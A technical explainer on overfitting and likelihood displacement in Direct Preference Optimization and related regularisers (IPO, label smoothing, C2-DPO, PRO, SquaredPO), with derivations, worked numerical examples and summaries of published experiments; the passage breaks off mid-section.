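# Overfitting to chosen and rejected responses in pairwise preference tuning, and the regularisers used against it

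## How pairwise preference tuning works and what overfitting means in it

Many language models go through pairwise preference tuning late in training, after they have learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF needs a separate model to score answers and a compute-intensive loop of sampling and scoring.

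Training on relative likelihood is a problem because the gap between two answers can widen while both become less likely. The probability they lose goes to other text, which nobody has judged.

### Log-probabilities, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Such products are tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

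$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-probability of about −100. More likely responses have log-probabilities closer to zero, and each drop of 1 divides the probability by $e$, about 2.7.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only example responses. Its loss is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples, so training makes those responses more likely. It also tends to make similar text more likely. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on preferred answers only, and the log-probability of the dispreferred answers rose too, on both of their full-scale datasets.

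Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for "loser"). Pairs are on-policy if the model in training generated both responses, and off-policy if people or other models wrote them. Rafailov and colleagues described a pipeline that starts with samples from the fine-tuned model itself, but added that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. When they had no fine-tuned model to match a dataset, they first ran SFT on the dataset's chosen responses to bring the model closer to the data. Pairs that begin on-policy become less so as training changes the model. Tajwar and colleagues class ordinary DPO as an offline method because it draws no new samples during training.

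### From reward to the DPO loss

To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response has a hidden score, here the reward $r(x, y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$:

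$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 3, that response has a probability of about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

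In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the pairs with this formula. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the one training starts from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the trained model generates, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty keeps the trained model generating responses on which the reward model is still accurate, and it preserves some variety in the output.

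DPO starts from the same objective, whose best solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But the equation can also run backwards, from the model to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

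Two responses to one prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels once the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference of their rewards. What remains contains only quantities that a computer can evaluate. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, maximise the probability of the observed labels, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$$

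Here $\rho(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response, which is its log-probability under the model in training, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, minus its log-probability under the reference model, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The margin $m$ is the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one. The log-ratio times $\beta$ serves as the reward, so DPO still learns a reward model, but not as a separate network. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a point readers often misunderstand.

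The gradient shows what one training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters against this gradient, towards making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, is the same for both responses. It equals $\beta/2$ at the start, when the margin is zero, and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly affect the update less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. They used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

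However, both gradients act on the same parameters. The gradient that lowers the probability of the rejected response can therefore also lower the probability of the chosen one, and by more than the chosen response's own gradient raises it.

### Three ways for the margin to grow

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the chosen and rejected responses both start with a log-probability of −100, the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose training lowers the chosen response to −120 and the rejected one to −150. The log-ratios are then −20 and −50, so the margin is 30 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(3)$, about 0.049. The loss has fallen sharply even though the chosen response is now $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times less likely than before. If that response is 100 tokens long, the typical probability of each token has fallen only from 0.37 to 0.30.

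Other end points give exactly the same loss.

| What happens | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both rise | −60 | −90 | 30 | 0.049 |
| Both fall | −120 | −150 | 30 | 0.049 |
| Chosen holds, rejected falls | −100 | −130 | 30 | 0.049 |

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as the three pathways of margin growth. It groups cases where the chosen response's likelihood rises with cases where it stays level, as long as the rejected response's likelihood falls. Most people have this pathway in mind when they describe preference tuning.

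All three outcomes occur in practice. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with competing summaries, and tracked log-probabilities on evaluation data. Both responses became more likely in one run and less likely in another, and the margin between them grew in both runs. A rise is worse when the rejected responses are unsafe, because the model becomes more likely to produce what it was being trained to avoid. If the chosen responses are correct solutions or come from a stronger model, a fall in their probability is the greater worry.

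When Tajwar and colleagues ran DPO on Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, with the AlpacaFarm preference data, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. With the larger Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from models of differing ability, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. They attribute the contrast to the greater difference between paired answers in UltraFeedback, given a model with enough capacity. This is a reasonable guess, but the model and data changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. In a toy problem where they varied only the number of prompts, the chosen response became more likely when there were few prompts and less likely when there were many.

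The margin alone does not show any of this. In a Pythia-410M run reported by Mouiche and Bahi (2026) in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, the chosen responses lost 11.90 log units and the rejected ones lost 26.35. The margin therefore grew by 14.45, which would look like success on a training dashboard. Responses unrelated to either lost 27.55, more than the rejected responses that training was meant to suppress.

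### Overfitting on each side of the pair

Overfitting ordinarily means that a model keeps improving on its training examples after its performance on new cases has stopped improving or begun to decline. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight drop in their model's win rate late in training and asked whether it was a case of over-optimisation, in which the training objective keeps improving but the output does not. In pairwise tuning, a model can overfit to either the chosen or the rejected response, and the overfitting looks quite different in each case.

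A model overfits to chosen responses by memorising them, learning the particular wording of the preferred answer along with, or instead of, whatever made it preferable. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) tested this with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO whose loss is lowest at a fixed margin. After IPO training, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had memorised 18.2% of one preference dataset, and the 7-billion-parameter version 19.5%. With reinforcement learning the figure was 0.9%. The gap makes sense because in reinforcement learning the preference text trains the reward model, and the language model never trains on it directly. But the rate depends heavily on the data, and the same two Gemma models memorised only 0.6% of a second dataset.

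Overfitting on the rejected side means continuing to lower the rejected response's probability after this has stopped being useful. In the worked example, with the chosen response at −120 and the rejected one at −150, the margin is 30 and the model already gives the correct label a probability of 95%. If the rejected response then falls to −200 and the chosen one stays fixed, the loss drops only from 0.049 to about 0.0003, but the rejected text becomes another $e^{50}$ times less likely. The model was never going to write that text anyway, but the update's effects on other responses can still change what it writes.

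*3D-Properties* (2024) describes this as the normal course of DPO. In its account, the likelihood of the rejected response changes much faster than that of the chosen one. As training proceeds, DPO has less control over whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely, until it does little except suppress the rejected one. The drops of 26.35 and 11.90 units on Pythia-410M are consistent with the faster change in the rejected response.

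### Likelihood displacement

Several papers in 2024 reported that DPO can make chosen responses less likely, although early DPO researchers had assumed the opposite. Pal and colleagues observed early that year that the chosen log-probability fell when the two responses in a pair differed by only a few edits. In April, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) credited them with the observation in *From r to Q* and argued that a fall is expected if the model first went through SFT on the chosen responses. Tajwar and colleagues published mixed results the same month. Later that year, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, cited six papers from 2024 that reported declines in both the chosen and rejected probabilities. They named the phenomenon likelihood displacement, the term now in use.

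Under their definition, displacement has occurred if, after training, the preference loss is lower than at the start and so is the average log-probability of the chosen responses over the dataset. Because this is an average, some chosen responses may still become more likely. The definition doesn't specify what happens to the rejected responses. The same test applies to a single pair. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes displacement more strongly, as a tendency of DPO to take the probability of both responses to zero.

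Displacement is also distinct from overfitting in the narrow sense of a gap between results on training and test data. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B with the same model after DPO training, using pairs kept out of training. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell on these pairs too, so the model had learned something general, though not what the people who assembled the pairs had intended.

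How much this matters depends on which responses gain the lost probability. A model's probabilities over all responses sum to one, so if the chosen and rejected responses together lose probability, responses outside the pair gain it, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. An open-ended request has many good answers, which leaves plenty of room for benign displacement. Mathematics leaves much less, because only a few responses to a problem are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) observes.

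To study both kinds in isolation, Razin and colleagues trained each model on a single prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with, and made each response one token long. They repeated each setting with ten randomly chosen prompts and recorded the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 on average, but the tokens that gained probability included "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a space before it, which mean the same thing. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that gained most included "Yes", the opposite answer.

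A more realistic test had the same outcome. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, with refusals as the preferred responses, lowered its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

The one-token experiment also shows that limited model capacity, the number of training examples, the length of responses and the initial round of SFT, all proposed as causes in earlier papers, are not necessary for displacement, though any of them may make it worse. Displacement appeared with one prompt and one token, and in base models without SFT. Later work has concentrated on three other explanations: that the loss constrains too little, that the probabilities of similar responses fall together, and that pushing down an already unlikely response lowers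 the probability of almost all others.

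## The view that the loss constrains too little

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so a preference pair determines how far apart the two responses should be but not how likely either should be. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They argue that earlier explanations of displacement focus on what happens during training and largely overlook this limitation of the loss itself.

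Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, compare fitting a label to solving one equation with two unknowns, because it fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. They add that the two probabilities can rise only until they sum to one, but can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

### One pair and three possible responses

The consequences are easiest to see in a model that can give only three responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, take such an example from Xu and colleagues. The responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and there is no prompt. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The whole dataset is one pair, in which $a$ beats $b$. The reference probabilities of $a$ and $b$ are equal, so they cancel, and the DPO loss is

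$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss can't be negative, and it equals zero whenever $\pi(b)$ is zero and $\pi(a)$ is not, however small $\pi(a)$ is. A model that always answers $a$ minimises the loss, but so does one that answers $a$ half the time and the bad response $c$ the other half. The second model has an average true reward of 0.5, which is lower than the 0.675 of the reference model that training started from. A model that answers $c$ 99% of the time and $a$ the remaining 1% also has a loss of zero.

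DPO treats $\beta$ times the log-ratio as a reward, so the half-and-half model also implies a ranking. At $\beta = 0.1$, $c$ gets a reward of 0.16 and $a$ gets 0.01. This ranking is consistent with the labels because none of them involves $c$.

Raising $\beta$ does not help either, although $\beta$ is supposed to control how closely the model stays to its reference. The same models minimise the loss at every value of $\beta$. Liu and colleagues explain that $\beta$ changes only the size of each example's gradient, not its direction. They propose adding an SFT term on the chosen response, which leaves the model that always answers $a$ as the only optimum.

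The example shows an outcome that the loss permits, but training may not reach it. Suppose each response had its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Gradient descent on the DPO loss would then raise the score of $a$, lower that of $b$ by the same amount and leave that of $c$ unchanged. After a change of 1 in each direction, the probabilities would be 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. The bad response, $c$, would have become less likely, and further training would approach the best possible model. Training could end with half the probability on $c$ only if updates also changed the scores of other responses, as they do in a real network because all responses share parameters.

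Guo and colleagues give a reason to expect the drift to be downward. After pretraining and SFT, both responses in a pair are far more likely than meaningless text, so general forgetting during further training will tend to lower their probabilities. Once the margin is wide enough, the loss does not push them back up. On this account, the freedom in the loss is necessary to explain the drift but not sufficient.

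### Why the margin has no stopping point

DPO also lacks a target for the margin. Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, traced this to the Bradley-Terry formula. If 80% of judges would prefer the chosen response, the formula implies a reward gap of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the best model has a margin of 13.9. But if a dataset contains only one judgement of each pair, the observed preference rate is 100%, which the formula can produce only with an infinite reward gap.

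The KL penalty cannot offset an infinite reward. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the best model gives the rejected response a probability of zero, even if that response was fairly likely under the reference model and a fifth of judges would have preferred it. In practice, training ends long before the margin becomes infinite. Asadi and colleagues point out that early stopping often keeps the model from fitting the labels completely. The length of training then partly determines how far the model moves from the reference model, which $\beta$ was meant to control.

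IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is a margin of 5, so the chosen response has become $e^5$, or about 148, times more likely relative to the rejected one. If the margin exceeds 5, the loss rises. A larger $\beta$ gives a smaller target, so $\beta$ again controls how far the model moves, even when every label agrees.

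Label smoothing produces a finite target while keeping the logistic loss. It treats each label as wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(\beta m) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

The version for DPO is known as conservative DPO. Its loss is lowest when the model gives the observed label a probability of exactly $1-\varepsilon$, which happens at a margin of

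$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, the target margin under the softened label is about 22. Asadi and colleagues show that IPO's target also corresponds to a softened label, which gives the chosen response a 62% chance of winning. They conclude that IPO avoids the infinite margin because of the soft label and doesn't need the squared loss to do so.

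| Loss, at β = 0.1 | Label probability at the optimum | Margin at the optimum | Gain of chosen over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 100% | Infinite | Infinite |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 90% | 22 | 3.5 billion times |
| IPO | 62% | 5 | 148 times |

IPO's squared loss holds the margin at its target more firmly than label smoothing does. At a margin of 30, the slope of the IPO loss back towards the target is five times as steep as at the start of training. With label smoothing, the slope is only about an eighth as steep as at the start. If other examples in the data push a model past the target, it will therefore return much more slowly with label smoothing.

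A finite target stops the endless suppression of rejected responses that a long training run can otherwise produce, but it does not fix the absolute probabilities of the responses, because both losses depend only on the margin. In the three-response example, IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ requires only that $a$ be 148 times as likely as $b$. Probabilities of 0.5 for $a$, 0.003 for $b$ and 0.497 for $c$ satisfy this, and so do 0.01, 0.00007 and 0.99. Researchers have observed displacement in models trained with IPO too. A finite target does not prevent memorisation either, since the Gemma models that memorised nearly a fifth of a preference dataset had gone through IPO training.

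### A penalty that covers only the pair

The usual defence of DPO is that its derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty over all responses, so the level should take care of itself. Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *C2-DPO*, a later version of the *C-3DPO* paper, undermine this defence by deriving the same loss from a much weaker penalty. Let $S_x$ be the set of responses to prompt $x$ that appear in the data, usually just the pair. Their alternative objective is

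$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \sum_{y \in S_x} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

At its optimum, the rewards of any two responses in $S_x$ differ by $\beta$ times the difference in their log-ratios. The DPO derivation uses only this property of the original optimum, so the remaining steps lead to the same loss. Minimising the loss therefore does not guarantee that a penalty applies to responses outside the data.

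The alternative objective also has an unwelcome optimum. If some unseen response has a fitted reward at least as high as those in the pair, both the chosen and the rejected response end with at most $1/e$, or 37%, of their reference probability. This happens because the penalty for a single response, $\pi \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, reaches its lowest value, which is negative, when $\pi$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}/e$. In the full KL divergence, the terms for other responses offset this, because those responses must gain whatever probability the pair loses. When the sum covers only the pair, those terms are missing, so making both responses less likely improves the objective.

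The three-response example shows how large the effect can be. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, let $a$ and $b$ have their true rewards of 1 and 0.5, and suppose the fitted reward of $c$ is mistakenly also 1. Under the full KL penalty, the best model gives $a$ a probability of 0.81 and $c$ a probability of 0.18. When the penalty covers only the pair, $a$ gets 0.17 and $c$ gets 0.83. The margin between $a$ and $b$ is 5 in both models, so their DPO losses are identical.

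The condition about unseen responses is easy to meet. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* notes that the pair is a tiny part of the response space, so some response outside it very probably has an equal or higher reward. A more serious reservation is that the theorem describes the optimum of the alternative objective. DPO's loss is compatible with both objectives, and the proof doesn't show that training will end at the worse optimum.

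Asadi and colleagues remove this freedom by constraining the pair's combined level. The logarithmic version requires the sum of the two log-probabilities to stay at its value under the reference model, and the identity version requires the same of the sum of the two probabilities. If either constraint holds exactly and the margin reaches a positive target, the chosen response must become more likely and the rejected one less likely. When both responses start equally likely, the identity version lets the chosen one at most double its probability, a gain of only 0.69 in log-probability. The logarithmic version lets the chosen response rise by as many log units as the rejected one falls.

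In practice the method, C2-DPO, uses a penalty and not a strict constraint. The squared logarithmic version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\big(\rho(y_w) + \rho(y_l)\big)^2$$

The experiments used $\lambda = 0.0002$. Even this small coefficient can matter, because log-probabilities of whole responses can move by tens of units and the penalty squares their sum. Four ways of reaching a margin of 30 have the same DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ but very different totals.

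| Outcome | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | DPO loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall | −20 | −50 | 0.049 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Both rise | 40 | 10 | 0.049 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Chosen holds, rejected falls | 0 | −30 | 0.049 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Equal and opposite changes | 15 | −15 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.05 |

The total loss for the joint fall in probability is higher than the 0.693 at the start of training. The penalty also discourages an outcome many developers would be happy with, in which the chosen response's probability holds steady and only the rejected response's probability falls.

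Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter chat model, on a paired version of UltraFeedback with 64,000 prompts. They tested four variants, combining each of the two constraints with an absolute or a squared penalty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each variant's answers with DPO's on 200 held-out prompts, and the researchers averaged the results over ten random seeds. All four variants beat DPO, and the two logarithmic ones did best. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades, those two also scored higher than DPO and three other methods for countering displacement. The logarithmic version also beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, and C2-DPO improved on DPO when the researchers trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts.

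With only 200 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and repeating the run with new seeds doesn't reduce the part that comes from the choice of prompts. The *C-3DPO* version also reports that raising the chosen response's probability did not always give the best final model, and that the best performance usually came when some unseen answers gained probability. If this is right, a constraint that keeps all the probability inside the pair would be too strict.

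### Restoring the rest of the regulariser

Guo and colleagues locate the fault inside the DPO loss itself, which they split into a part that uses the preference label and a part that doesn't. For a single pair, with $z = \beta m$, the split is

$$-\log \sigma(z) = -\frac{z}{2} + D(z) + \log 2$$

Here $D(z)$ is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(z)$. The term $-z/2$ pushes the chosen response's log-ratio up and the rejected one's down, with the same strength at any margin. The term $D(z)$ is zero when the two log-ratios are equal and grows as they separate, whichever response is ahead. At a margin of 30 and $\beta = 0.1$, the three terms are −1.5, 0.856 and 0.693, which add up to the loss of 0.049.

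They prove that the same split holds for the loss over a whole distribution of responses. The label-dependent part, which they call the optimizer, becomes a separate term for each response. This term multiplies the response's log-probability by a score, which is its average win rate minus one half. The regulariser averages $D$ over all pairs of responses. When it covers every possible response, it is zero only if all log-ratios are equal. Because probabilities sum to one, equal log-ratios mean that the model matches its reference exactly.

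Ordinary DPO computes the regulariser only on the labelled pair. The probabilities of both responses can then fall together without increasing $D$, so the loss again constrains them too little. But the regulariser doesn't need labels, so there is no reason to restrict it to labelled responses.

With the complete regulariser, any optimal model gives every unseen response the same fixed multiple, $C$, of its reference probability. Responses with a positive score end above that multiple, and responses with a negative score end below it. If a prompt has only one pair in the data, the chosen response must therefore become more likely than it was under the reference model. If $C$ is less than one, every other response has lost probability, so the chosen one must have gained it. If $C$ is one or more, the chosen response's multiple is above $C$ and therefore above one. When a prompt has several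 preferred responses, individual ones may still become less likely.

No computer can sum over every response. Drawing extra samples would help only a little, because generating text is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on it, and a finite sample would still omit almost all responses. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) instead groups all unseen responses into a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no computation.

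For pairwise data, one version of PRO is equivalent to DPO with added artificial comparisons, which label the chosen and rejected responses as each tied with the hyper response. A typical response of 100 tokens has a tiny probability, so the hyper response has a probability of nearly one both before and after training. Its log-ratio therefore stays close to zero, which gives the other two a fixed reference point. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and labelled responses make up half the weight in the regulariser, the optimum for a single pair has a log-ratio of about 5.3 for the chosen response and −5.3 for the rejected one, so both the margin of 10.6 and the level are finite.

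PRO no longer distinguishes between unseen responses. It fixes their total probability but not how it is divided among them. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, because the vast majority of unseen responses start out extremely unlikely and will remain so after a moderate increase. But for long responses the total is close to one in any case, so fixing it rules out very little. Probability could shift from unlabelled refusals to unlabelled harmful answers without changing the regulariser's value, because both belong to the hyper response.

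The first experiment trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 170,000 pairs that covers helpfulness and harmlessness. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's answers became much longer during training, and their win rate against the dataset's preferred responses dropped substantially. Under PRO, length and win rate stayed close to their values at the first evaluation, and the preferred responses became more likely. The experiment also tested Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate judgements of good and bad responses. KTO's average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and its win rate dropped by 6.64%, even though its loss isn't contrastive and underdetermination should therefore not affect it. Longer and worse answers can evidently have other causes, so they are an uncertain sign of underdetermination.

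The researchers trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with a range of $\beta$ values and reported each method's best results. PRO's largest advantage over DPO was on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where it scored 29.02 to DPO's 19.22. On MT-Bench it scored 6.06 to DPO's 5.52. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judges answers to 805 prompts, PRO's win rate was 20.21% to DPO's 18.36% after a correction for length, but DPO was slightly ahead without the correction, at 19.80% to 19.56%. DPO also did slightly better on ARC's science questions. The non-contrastive methods KTO and NCA scored 25.69 and 26.43 on IFEval. Three quite different losses that depend on absolute likelihoods therefore each remove most of DPO's deficit on that test, which supports the diagnosis better than PRO's lead alone.

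Even a complete regulariser guarantees that an optimum exists only if its weight exceeds a certain threshold. In a harder test, Guo and colleagues labelled responses individually as desired or undesired and discarded 99% of the desired ones. With the $\beta$ that had worked best on the full data, PRO's win rate was only 5.57%, and the model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Increasing $\beta$ tenfold and then a hundredfold didn't solve the problem. Increasing the regulariser's weight from 2.5 to 17.5 raised the win rate to 57.21%, higher than the 53.37% PRO achieved with all the data. This result agrees with the view that $\beta$ alone is a poor control.

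### Changing the divergence

C2-DPO and PRO both add something to the DPO loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* instead replaces the KL divergence from which the loss derives. An $f$-divergence measures the distance between two distributions by applying a function $f$ to the ratio of their probabilities:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

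Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence. Other functions lead to DPO-like losses in which the slope $f'(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the log-ratio. The paper proves that, for smooth functions, the derivation works exactly when this slope goes to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero. This condition ensures that the best model gives every response some probability. Earlier work also required $f$ to be convex, which is unnecessary.

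A further condition concerns displacement and generalises the $1/e$ result. Suppose the penalty covers only the responses in the data, $f$ has its minimum at some ratio $c$ no greater than one, and an unseen response has a fitted reward at least as high as theirs. Then the optimal model gives each response in the data at most $c$ times its reference probability. For the KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e$. To avoid a guaranteed fall in these probabilities, $f$ must have its minimum at a ratio of one or more. The paper proves that this condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient.

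SquaredPO uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which meets both conditions and has its minimum at exactly one. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\rho(y_w)\,e^{-\rho(y_w)} - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\,e^{-\rho(y_l)}\Big)$$

This resembles DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, which increases as the response becomes less likely. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in the paper's experiments, a rejected response that has fallen by 5 log units contributes 7.4 to the difference in rewards, which alone gives the label a probability of 99.9%. DPO would need a margin of 742 log units for the same result, so SquaredPO's gradient becomes negligible far earlier.

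However, the loss still allows both responses to fall together. If the chosen response falls by 20 log units and the rejected one by 50, the rejected response's term is so much larger that the loss is still practically zero. SquaredPO protects against this mainly by stopping the updates before the responses have moved that far, an effect that no theorem about optimal models describes.

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs (passes through the data). GPT-4 then compared the trained model's summaries of 512 validation posts with the untrained model's. The test included χPO, an earlier method that combines the KL divergence with another divergence to limit over-optimisation.

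| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the severe deterioration that DPO showed with repeated training, but its win rate never rose above 51%, where 50% means no improvement over the starting model. Its stability may partly reflect how little it changed the quality of the summaries in either direction. The researchers used standard settings for DPO and did not tune SquaredPO, so a better result may be possible. After one epoch, the two methods were nearly level on general benchmarks, with length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO, and MT-Bench scores of 7.924 and 7.925.

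The chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, though by less than under DPO and without the most extreme drops. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. These figures come from one model, trained on one dataset with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They fit the claim that DPO's loss contains nothing to raise a chosen response's probability again once it has begun to fall.

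## The view that similar chosen and rejected responses fall together

The explanations so far concern what the loss permits. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds another, attributing displacement to a missing normalisation of DPO's implicit reward. But the loss permits the probabilities of both responses to rise together or fall together, so explaining which happens requires looking at the updates. The rival view is that an update that lowers the probability of the rejected response also tends to lower that of the chosen one when the two are similar.

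### How one update moves both responses

Let $s_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and $s_l$ the same for the rejected response. Each gradient points in the direction that raises its response's log-probability fastest, and its length, $|s_w|$ or $|s_l|$, is the rate of that rise. The loss affects each parameter update only through two numbers, which Chen and colleagues call incentives. The chosen incentive $d_w$ is how much the loss falls per unit rise in the chosen log-probability, and the rejected incentive $d_l$ is how much it falls per unit drop in the rejected log-probability. In DPO, both equal $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$.

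Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under it, the parameters move at the rate $d_w s_w - d_l s_l$. Each log-probability then changes at a rate equal to the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = d_w |s_w|^2 - d_l\,(s_w \cdot s_l)$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = d_w\,(s_w \cdot s_l) - d_l |s_l|^2$$

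In the first equation, the term $d_w|s_w|^2$ is the direct effect of training on the chosen response, and always raises its probability. The other term is a side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability. It lowers the chosen response's probability too whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction.

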